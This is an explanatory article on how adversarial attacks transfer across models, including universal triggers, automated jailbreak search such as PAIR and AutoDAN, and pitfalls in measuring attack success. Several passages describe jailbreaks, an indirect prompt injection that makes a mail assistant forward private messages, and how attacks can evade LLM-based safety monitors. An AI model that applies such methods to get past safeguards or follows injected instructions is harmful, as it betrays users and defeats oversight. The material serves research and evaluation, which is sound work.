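# How adversarial attacks generalise across AI models: transfer, universal triggers and automated search

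## What does it mean for an attack to generalise?

An adversarial attack is an input altered or written to cause a machine-learning model to make an error or break its rules. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on spam filters in 2004 and on deep neural networks for images about a decade later. They now also study attacks on the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. An attack generalises when it works beyond the case it was built for. It may fool a second model or cause errors on many more inputs than its author tried. An automated search may also find attacks that work on models that were not used in the search.

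The standard example starts with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increased it. The change was about as small as the finest difference an 8-bit image file can record, so a person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon with high confidence. Adversarial inputs can also fool logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field. An attack can also be visible, such as stickers on a road sign or an odd but readable paragraph of text, as long as the model's response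 is wrong by some standard of correct behaviour.

Goodfellow and his co-authors could calculate the pixel changes because they had white-box access. They had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and could compute its gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input affects the model's error. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, places "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it. A closed model runs only on its provider's service, so outsiders have only black-box access.

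Hiding a model's gradient gives it only limited protection. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a classifier that returns only its top label. The attacker no longer knows how to change a picture to fool the classifier, but every picture that fooled it before still does. The attacker can therefore train a separate model, build attacks on that model, and send them to the classifier, often with success. The model used to build an attack is called the surrogate model, and the model under attack is called the target model.

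An attack on a language model usually makes it break a rule rather than give a wrong label. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and point out that the victim is often the model's own user. For instance, text hidden in an email can lead a mail assistant to forward private messages to a stranger.

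### Across models, across inputs, and by automated search

Transfer is generalisation across models, where an attack built on a surrogate model succeeds on a target model. Researchers noticed it in the earliest work on neural image classifiers. For language models, *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transferability as the ability of a jailbreak prompt optimised for one model to draw harmful answers from others, even if their architecture or training data differ. In its example, a prompt from AutoDAN, an automatic jailbreak generator, succeeded on both a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and OPT-125M, which is more than 500 times smaller. Transfer is far from certain. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that it depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the surrogate model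 and how similarly the two models represent their inputs.

An attack generalises across inputs when a single fixed perturbation or string, called a universal trigger, works on many of them. The attacker optimises the trigger over a set of examples, whereas the panda attack needed only one picture. A trigger is data-universal if it causes errors on most inputs from a dataset, and prompt-universal if it works when attached to many different requests to a language model. An attack can be universal without transferring to other models, or transfer while working for only one request. It can also do both, as with the universal image perturbations Vassilev and colleagues describe, which carry over between network architectures.

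The remaining form involves an automated search loop, a program or AI agent that proposes attacks or attack methods, scores them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. In PAIR, a widely used loop, one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target model's answers and an automated score for each answer. Such a loop generalises if the attacks or methods it finds on its practice models also work on models it never queried.

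The claim that an attack "works on many models" is ambiguous, because different things can carry over. An input built on one model may work unchanged on another. A general strategy, such as wrapping a request in role play, may work across models even though the wording changes from case to case. Or an algorithm may work on many models but have to run afresh on each one, producing a different input every time.

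Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft Research, give notation that separates the finished input from the algorithm that produces it. An attack instance is a transformation τ that turns a request P into an altered prompt P′. A method takes a model to build the attack on, a set of requests and a scoring rule, and returns a collection of such transformations. A direct attack is built on the target itself, and a transfer attack is built on some other model. Sending an unchanged P′ to a second model tests whether the finished input carries over. Running the method again to build new attacks on the second model tests the algorithm. A high score on that second test shows that both models have weaknesses, but not that they share one.

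*GUARD* (2025), which generates role-play scenarios to test whether models uphold guidelines, gives some idea of how a strategy differs from a finished text. Its evaluation saved the scenarios generated for each model and replayed them on the others. They succeeded more than 60% of the time for every pair of models and 81.8% of the time at best, while saved prompts from PAIR dropped to 27.8% in one transfer to GPT-3.5. This is not a pure test of strategy, because a saved scenario is still a piece of text, and the comparison comes from GUARD's own developers. It is still plausible that a scenario with room for the request depends less on one model's quirks than a prompt refined against that model.

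A finished input takes only one query to use, but a provider who has seen it can block that exact text. An algorithm may need hundreds of queries to each target, which a provider can notice and limit.

Generalisation matters more as services come to share components. Developers adapt the same foundation model, a model trained on broad data, to many products, so an input that works on the foundation model may also work on products from otherwise unrelated companies. Safety monitors built on language models may not help much, since they can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. Systems that share a component in this way form a monoculture, and the danger depends on how often attacks carry over between them.

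### One experiment, three results

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded can be a person, a simple text-matching rule or, most often now, another language model. Suppose a researcher writes 100 requests that a model should refuse and builds one attack for each against model A. Of these attacks, 80 succeed on A. The researcher then tries all 100 attacks on model B. Twenty succeed on B, all of them among the 80 that succeeded on A. B also answers 15 of the 100 requests when they are sent without an attack.

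| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on B | 20 of 100 = 20% | How often does an attack from the whole batch work on B? |
| Transfer rate among attacks that worked on A | 20 of 80 = 25% | How often does an attack work on B once the attacker has thrown out those that failed on A? |
| Gain over the unattacked rate | 20% − 15% = 5 points | How much did the attack add? |

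All of these are correct, but each on its own can give a quite different impression of model B. *SEMA* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation, uses the 25% version on the sensible grounds that an attacker can try prompts on a small or open-weight model first and send only the successful ones to a large or closed target. The gain is the better guide to whether weaknesses carry over from A to B, because 15 requests succeeded with no help from A.

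In image classification, the gain and the raw rate hardly differ. Goodfellow and colleagues tested attacks on an ordinary digit classifier and a version trained to resist attacks. Both misread only about 1% of unaltered digits, so there is little to subtract. Attacks built on the ordinary classifier caused errors 19.6% of the time on the resistant one, while attacks built on the resistant one caused errors 40.9% of the time on the ordinary one. The transfer rate therefore depends on which model the attack was built on and which model it was used against, as well as on the attack itself.

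For language models, by contrast, the success rate can be high even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large study of jailbreaks in which this rate ranged from 31% to 52% across models, partly because some of the supposedly harmful requests were not clearly harmful. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how subscriptions to adult websites work, and only one of ten requests about political activity clearly broke the provider's policy. Answering such requests is not a failure, but each answer raises the attack success rate.

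The number of samples per attack can change the measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. Language models usually answer with some randomness, and many studies count a request as a success if any of K answers is harmful. If each answer has a chance p of being harmful and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 2% and K is 50, this is 64%.

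Chouldechova and colleagues show the effect in a published comparison where one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31% on the same Llama 2 model. The first method had sampled 392 answers per request, and the second only one. In their own test, they sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study that the requests came from reported 31% for a single plain try and 88% for its best jailbreak. The judges were not identical, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from repeated tries. In the worked example, a researcher who gave the attacks 50 tries on B and the plain requests one try would report a large gain that might have nothing to do with model A.

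Judges bring errors of their own. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study should expect to report is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Two models with the same α will seem to differ in safety if the judge makes different errors on their answers. The same goes for attacked and plain requests. Suppose that B truly complies with 10 of the 100 requests whether or not the attack is there. A judge that wrongly flags 5 of the 90 harmless answers to plain requests, and 10 of the 90 to attacked ones, will report 15% and 20%, and the whole gain of 5 points is then judge error.

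Errors of this kind turn up in real results. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the ranking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated judges did little better than chance when compared with over 6,000 human labels for answers from four open-weight models. The labellers saw only answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result describes doubtful cases and leaves out the plain refusals that make up most outputs. Sampling many answers per request makes the problem worse, since every extra answer is another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, then with 50 independent samples per request it will report success on about 40% of requests to a model that never complied.

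Counting only the attacks that succeeded on A also changes which requests are in the sample. The 80 requests on which the attack succeeded may well be milder than the other 20, in which case B would answer more of them without an attack. The 25% figure should therefore be compared with B's unattacked rate on those same 80 requests. The gain on them could be anywhere from 6.25 points, if they include all 15 of B's unattacked failures, to 25 points, if they include none. The overall gain of 5 points could also be due to chance. If the attacked and plain runs are treated as independent samples of 100, the 95% interval around that gain runs from about −5.5 to 15.5 points, though comparing the runs request by request could narrow it.

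Even a reliable success rate does not by itself measure how safe a model is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security vendor's research arm, points out that the rate also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. Attacks that generalise more widely are less useful for ranking the models they break. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models, a tester cannot use that rate to tell them apart.

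## Why can an input built against one model fool another?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a tiny perturbation that fools one neural network often fools others. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to an image that produced a wrong label, then gave the altered images to other networks. Networks that learn the same task usually end up with different weights, because training starts from random ones, so the perturbations could have been accidents of one network's training and had no effect on the others.

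In their most telling test, they split 60,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then built attacks on each network and scaled the perturbations up to the same size. The table shows the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

| Attack built on | Smaller network, first half | Larger network, first half | Smaller network, second half |
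|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, first half | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Larger network, first half | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Smaller network, second half | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise of the same size) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Networks that shared training images failed on nearly all of the attacks built against each other. The failure rate was 22% to 50% for networks trained on separate halves of the data, still many times the rate for random noise. Before the researchers enlarged the perturbations, the rate between halves was only 5.1% to 8.2%, so transfer also depended on the strength of the attack.

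Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suggested that adversarial inputs might lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of possible images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. This view makes transfer hard to explain, because two networks would need to have pockets in the same places.

### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the direction of a perturbation matters much more than the exact point it reaches. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score for an input x is w·x. A perturbation η changes that score by w·η, whatever the original input was. If the attacker may move each input value by at most ε, the most damaging method is that of the panda attack, which moves every value by the full ε, with the sign of each weight giving the direction. The score then changes by ε × m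 × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. This change grows with n even if ε stays the same, so thousands of invisible changes to the input can add up to a large change in the score.

Suppose model A has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker moves every input by 0.1 in the direction that pushes A's score towards the wrong answer. Each input contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together they move the score by 1.0. If the attacker had picked the directions at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.03.

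The attacker sends the same input to model B, whose weights match the first model's in size but not always in sign. If the signs agree on 70% of the input values, 700 values push B's score in the harmful direction by a total of 0.7 and the other 300 push it back by 0.3, so the score moves by 0.4. If the signs agree on only half of the values, the two groups cancel and the score does not move. In general, the shift is 2p − 1, where p is the share of input values on which the signs agree.

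B can therefore differ from A on hundreds of inputs and still be vulnerable. Whether B's label changes depends on how far its score was from the threshold. A shift of 0.4 is enough if the score was 0.3 away, but not if it was 0.5 away. In the second case, the attacker would have to move each input by more than 0.125. This is one reason the enlarged perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues transferred so much better.

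Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are built from components that behave almost linearly, because this makes them easier to train. They also suggested that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they built attacks on a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near the patterns it has learned. When the deep network and the linear classifier both made an error, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. If adversarial inputs lay in scattered pockets, there would be no reason to expect such agreement.

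Later evidence contradicts the strict form of the linear account. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumed that a network is close to linear in the region around an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by dividing the input space into regions within which a network is exactly linear. The adversarial image lay many regions away from the original, and attack directions crossed more regions than random directions did. However, an attack can transfer without exact linearity if its combined effect across these regions pushes both models' scores the wrong way.

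### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

If a perturbation only has to point roughly the right way, many different perturbations should work on the same image. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted them in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* by looking for perturbations perpendicular to one another. Suppose a perturbation succeeds if it has at least a fraction α of the effect of the best one of the same length. In a linear approximation, about 1/α² perpendicular directions then succeed, up to the number of input dimensions. If α is one fifth, about 25 directions succeed.

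For two fully connected networks that classify digits, the researchers found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate model, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the target 89% of the time. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters. The researchers found 15 directions that fooled the surrogate, and only about 2 of them also fooled the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

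They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the points where a model's label changes. Moving from a digit in the adversarial direction, they reached the surrogate's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 away from it. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target had gone through adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked images with their correct labels. Their attacks had a length of 5, easily enough to cross both boundaries. A minimal perturbation barely crosses the surrogate's boundary, so even a small gap can stop it from transferring.

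One of their attacks needed no surrogate because it took its direction entirely from the data. It shifted images of 3s and 7s towards the wrong class, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Models that separate the digits partly by the difference between these averages will share a weakness to this attack, however they were built.

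Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case where attacks do not transfer between two models, even though both are accurate and vulnerable. They started with a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two central pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

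Neither pixel identifies the digit by itself, so the linear model cannot use the mark. But the product of the two pixels identifies it perfectly, and the quadratic model learned to rely on that product. Both models were easy to fool, but by different perturbations. Attacks on the linear model altered the digit's strokes and had no effect on the quadratic model, which could be fooled only by flipping the sign of the central pixels. To fool both, an attacker had to combine the two perturbations. The example is artificial, but it shows that for an attack to transfer, the models must rely on some of the same features as well as being vulnerable.

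### Gradient alignment and the choice of surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea of a shared direction into a formula. They measured transfer by the increase in the target's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a small perturbation of length ε built on the surrogate,

increase in loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

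where ‖g‖ is the size of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the gradients of the surrogate and the target. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The worked example is a special case that uses the harmful change in score in place of the loss. The perturbation has a length of about 3.16, B's gradient has a size of about 0.316, and the cosine is 0.4 when the signs agree on 70% of inputs. Multiplying these three numbers gives the same shift of 0.4.

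According to the formula, an attack might fail because the target is insensitive to small changes or because its gradient points in a different direction from the surrogate's. Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, the variability of the surrogate. If retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of data would greatly change its loss around an input, the attacker may be exploiting a quirk of one training run.

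They tested these ideas on images of 8s and 9s, training each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a separate 5,900. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines, neural networks and random forests, which are collections of decision trees. For each type they trained a more complex version and a simpler one, mostly by varying regularisation, a penalty in training that favours smoother functions. Within each type, the complex version was the more vulnerable target and the simple version was the better surrogate. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. Attacks also tended to keep more of their white-box effect after transfer when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's.

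The same patterns appeared when they tried to disguise malicious Android apps by adding up to 30 features to each, except that random forests, which were easy to fool on digits, were much harder to fool on malware. The digit attack changed almost every pixel, so it was likely to change some decision on every path through a tree. In one tree, for example, a decision depended on whether a pixel's value exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised it from 0 to 0.028. The malware attack changed only a few features and usually left most of the trees unaffected.

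These comparisons hold only within one type of model, because a larger gradient does not always mean a more vulnerable model. Doubling all of B's weights would double its gradient, but also the distance between each ordinary score and a threshold at zero, so no additional labels would change. Measuring alignment also requires white-box access to the target. For language models, researchers have looked for other measures of similarity, such as the one Angell and colleagues used.

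Alignment here refers to gradients with respect to the input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves that attacks on internal representations typically fail to transfer, even between networks that compute identical functions.

### Predictive but fragile features

Gradient alignment describes when transfer happens, but not why separately trained models should have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for an explanation in the training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that the feature tends to predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this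 test is non-robust. Faint textures that usually accompany cats might be an example. Training optimises for accuracy and does not penalise the use of such features. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones, and an attack that alters them will work on both.

To show that these features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They might take a picture of a dog, alter it slightly until a trained model called it a cat, and label it "cat", though a person would still plainly see a dog. They trained a new model only on these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new model scored 63.3% when they chose the wrong labels at random. A model trained on the original pictures scored 95.3%, and guessing would give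 10%.

A stricter version gave each class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled as cats. A model that learned the visible shape of a dog from this set would call a real dog a cat. The new model still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the perturbations must have added something that helped it recognise real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues then linked this result to transfer. They trained five network designs on mislabelled pictures made with one standard network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the original network's attacks fooled most often. This fits the feature account, but five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles the original network might score high on both measures for other reasons.

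Critics soon questioned how much the experiments prove. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. This objection is weaker for the fixed-label version, where traces of the visible class would point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered pictures labelled only with another model's errors and found that it still generalised to correctly labelled pictures. The second model apparently recovered some of what the first had learned, and the same effect may explain part of the original result.

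Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial images that exploit oddities of one classifier rather than any property of the data. These images do not transfer to other models, and a new model cannot learn to classify well from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist and say they support their view of transfer, since attacks that contain no useful features also fail to transfer. That seems right, but it narrows the claim, because shared fragile features may explain why many attacks transfer without explaining all attacks.

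### Where the accounts compete

All of these accounts imply that models trained on similar data should share more weaknesses. They disagree more about which model makes the best surrogate. A simple reading of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that an adversarially trained model should be a poor surrogate, because it has learned to rely less on the fragile features that ordinary models share. Demontis and colleagues would expect it to be a good surrogate if the training has made it smoother.

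Later evidence favours the second prediction. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained image models produce attacks that transfer better. Its analysis of which pixels influence each model suggests that this is because these models relied on broader, more meaningful parts of the picture, while ordinary models relied on narrow details that differed more between designs. Adversarial training can therefore protect a model from attack and also make it more useful to attackers as a surrogate.

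The feature account is compatible with this result if robustness is a matter of degree. A feature that survives a tiny perturbation may fail under a larger one. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) builds on the idea that slightly robust networks learn features that many other networks also learn. An attack would then transfer through any feature that both models use, provided the perturbation is large enough to alter it. Transfer would depend more on how widely models share the feature than on how fragile it is.

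The advice to use simple surrogates does not imply that a small neural network is always a better surrogate than a large one, because Demontis and colleagues compared smoother and less smooth versions of the same type of model. *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer from smaller to larger members of the same family, such as DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, even without adversarial training. This is more likely due to the similar features these networks learn than to the surrogate's size.

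Which similarities matter can depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors that differed in their underlying network and training data. Sharing the underlying network had more effect on transfer for one attack method, while sharing pretraining and training data had more effect for another. The study did not measure gradients or representations, so its results don't explain this difference. They are evidence against treating the similarity of two models as a single fixed number. A low transfer rate may also only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target.

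*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) applies the feature account to universal triggers. Perturbations that worked on many images transferred much less well to other networks than perturbations made for a single image. The study infers from this lower transfer rate that models share fewer of the features that universal perturbations exploit, so it does not test the feature account independently.

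A newer explanation attributes the shared weakness to how networks store information. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which forces the concepts to overlap. If a network stores three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart on a plane, raising one by 1 lowers the measured value of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to change one concept through the others.

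In synthetic models where the researchers controlled the amount of overlap, this was enough to create adversarial vulnerability, and models trained on similar data developed similar patterns of interference. Attacks could then transfer without exploiting a pattern that predicts the label in the data. Stevinson and colleagues present this explanation as a complement to the earlier ones. Their experiments show that the mechanism can make models vulnerable, but not how much of the transfer between large models it explains.

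### Why attack several surrogates at once?

An attacker who does not know the target can build one input to fool several surrogates at once, which is called an ensemble attack. The linear example shows why this should help. Suppose the attacker has three surrogates, each of which agrees in sign with B on 70% of inputs, and their disagreements with B are independent. If the attacker follows the majority sign for each input, it agrees with B on 78.4% of inputs, so B's score moves by 0.57 instead of the 0.4 achieved with one surrogate. With five such surrogates, the shift is 0.67. If the three surrogates were identical, the shift would stay at 0.4.

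This gain comes with a weaker effect on each surrogate. An attack built on a single surrogate moves that surrogate's score by the full 1.0, whereas the attack chosen by majority vote moves each of the three scores by only 0.58 on average. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) proves a more general version of this trade-off. Attacks transfer better when they are strong against the surrogates and when the surrogates are diverse, but increasing either strength or diversity can reduce the other.

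The other accounts also give reasons to build an attack against several surrogates. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, a perturbation that fools several models lies where their adversarial regions overlap, so it is less likely to depend on a region peculiar to one of them. In Demontis and colleagues' terms, combining the surrogates' gradients cancels some of the parts on which they disagree and reduces the effect of any one training run. On the feature account, the attack has to alter features that several models use, which a new model is more likely to use too.

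Near-copies offer little of this benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks that differed only in their random choices during training and combined their outputs into one classifier. Attacks built on a single member caused this classifier to err 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for attacks built on all twelve. The classifier included the surrogates, so this was not a test on an unseen model, but it suggests that using all twelve adds little when an attack on one already works on the rest.

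Adding more surrogates will not help if none of them uses a feature that the target depends on. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with altered digits, for example, no number of linear surrogates would show an attacker that the quadratic model relied on the two central pixels.

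## How can one trigger work on almost every input?

A universal trigger has to fool one model on many inputs, and a linear classifier shows how this can happen. Adding the same perturbation to any input shifts its score by the same amount, so a perturbation that lowers the score by 1.0 flips the label of every input that scored between 0 and 1. It cannot flip inputs that already had the other label, so if the two classes are equally common, one perturbation can fool the classifier on at most about half of the inputs.

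Deep networks are a harder case because their gradients differ from one input to the next. So the perturbation that made a model label the panda a gibbon might not change its label for a photograph of a bus.

### One perturbation for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that was small enough for people to barely notice and that satisfied

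P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where k(x) is the label that the network gives to image x, and δ is the share of images on which the attacker accepts failure.

They built v up over a sample of images. For the first image, they found the smallest change that pushed it across a decision boundary and used it as the starting v. They then applied v to the second image. If the image's label changed, they left v alone, and if not, they added the smallest extra change that would alter the label. Whenever v exceeded the size limit, they shrank it back. This could undo earlier progress, so they went through the sample repeatedly until v changed the labels of enough images.

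The sample was 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and the test set was 50,000 other photographs. Adding v moved each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the test images, depending on the network. These rates were within two percentage points of those on the sample, so v's effect was not limited to the images used to build it. A sample of only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, still gave a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's label for more than 30% of new images.

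These fooling rates measure how often the predicted label changes. They include any cases where the perturbation corrects a wrong label, so they aren't quite the same as a loss of accuracy.

The researchers also tried each perturbation on five other networks. The table gives the percentage of test images whose label changed.

| Built on | Same network | Average of the other five | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five |
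|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 50.4 | 42.1 | 71.8 (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 49.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 (VGG-F) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 42.9 | 39.2 | 46.2 (VGG-F) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 | 73.1 (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 73.5 (VGG-16) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 50.5 (GoogLeNet) |

Every perturbation was less effective on a new network, but each still fooled it at least 39% of the time. Transfer was strongest between closely related networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. It also depended on the surrogate network. Perturbations from VGG-16 fooled the other five networks 62% of the time on average, compared with 43% for those from GoogLeNet.

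### Shared directions in the decision boundary

The smallest perturbation that fools a network on a given image points towards the nearest decision boundary. If these directions were unrelated from image to image, the best universal perturbation would do little better than random noise. Random noise would have to be about ten times as large as the universal perturbation v to fool the network on a typical image.

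Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these directions for many images and found that most of them lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images have. They compared three perturbations of equal length on CaffeNet. A random one changed 10% of labels, a random one from within the 100 main shared directions changed 38%, and the one they had built changed 85%. The 38% result is the most informative because that perturbation was chosen without searching for a good attack. It did well only because it lay among directions the images shared.

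A year later, a follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), found this explanation incomplete. It proved that if decision boundaries are flat near the images, and the directions towards them span m dimensions, there is a universal perturbation whose length grows with √m. (The perturbation may have to be added to some images and subtracted from others, as in the linear case.) For a linear classifier, m is at most one less than the number of classes, so the perturbation can be small. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the result does not guarantee a perturbation as small as the ones the researchers had already found.

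Curvature was the missing part. Suppose an image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary. Moving it sideways, parallel to the boundary, never takes it across. But if the boundary bends around the image like a circle of radius 5, with the nearest point still at distance 1, the image crosses after moving sideways by √(2 × 5 − 1) = 3 in either direction. If the boundaries near many images bend in the same sideways direction, a single step in that direction takes them all across.

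The follow-up proved that small universal perturbations must exist under these conditions and reported that deep networks meet them. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that images largely share the curved directions and the limits these directions put on the distance to the boundary. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) states that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in these shared directions.

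The geometry of the boundaries does not explain what the network detects in those directions. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) argues that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, strong enough that the photograph underneath acts like noise. In *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), for example, perturbations built to produce the label "sea lion" contain a pattern that people can recognise as a sea lion. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* found that, unlike ordinary perturbations, universal ones concentrate their effect in regions that make sense to people and still work when shifted across the image.

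A recognisable sea lion is less surprising when the attacker targeted that class. But the original experiments had no target class, and the perturbation still sent most images to a few "dominant" labels. This fits the feature account and is compatible with the geometric one, because a direction in which many boundaries bend may also be a direction that the network uses as strong evidence for some class.

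### One phrase for a whole dataset

An attacker cannot make invisible changes to text, but can add words to it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short trigger t that minimises

E[L(ỹ, f(t; x))],

where the average E is over inputs x from a dataset, f(t; x) is the model's output when t is attached to x, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and the loss L is small when the model produces it. Attacking one text would mean minimising the loss for that text alone. The average favours words that work on many texts.

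Words cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the researchers used the model's gradient to estimate which word substitutions would lower the average loss on a batch of examples. They kept the best substitutions and repeated the process. The search required white-box access, but anyone could use the finished trigger.

A three-word trigger cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The search excluded words that express sentiment, so the triggers did not simply insert an opposite opinion. Accuracy on positive reviews fell as triggers got longer, from 46% with one added word to 13% with ten.

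The largest drops in accuracy came on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man plays a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music". Wallace and colleagues used two surrogate models to choose one word to add to the second sentence, then tested it on a third model, the target. Each of the five best words reduced the target's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to about 1% or less.

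They also used the SQuAD dataset to attack models that answer a question by copying a phrase from a paragraph. The trigger contained a false answer, and the attack counted as a success only if the model returned exactly that answer. They built each trigger using a model called BiDAF and then tested it on three others.

| Question type | BiDAF (surrogate) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo word vectors | Character-based BiDAF |
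|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

Transfer varied much more here than for SNLI. The "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo model than on the model it was built on, though the test had only 155 "why" questions. The "who" trigger barely worked on the ELMo model. Building triggers on two copies of BiDAF with different random starts often helped. For example, success on "where" questions for the ELMo model rose from 5.9% to 30.7%.

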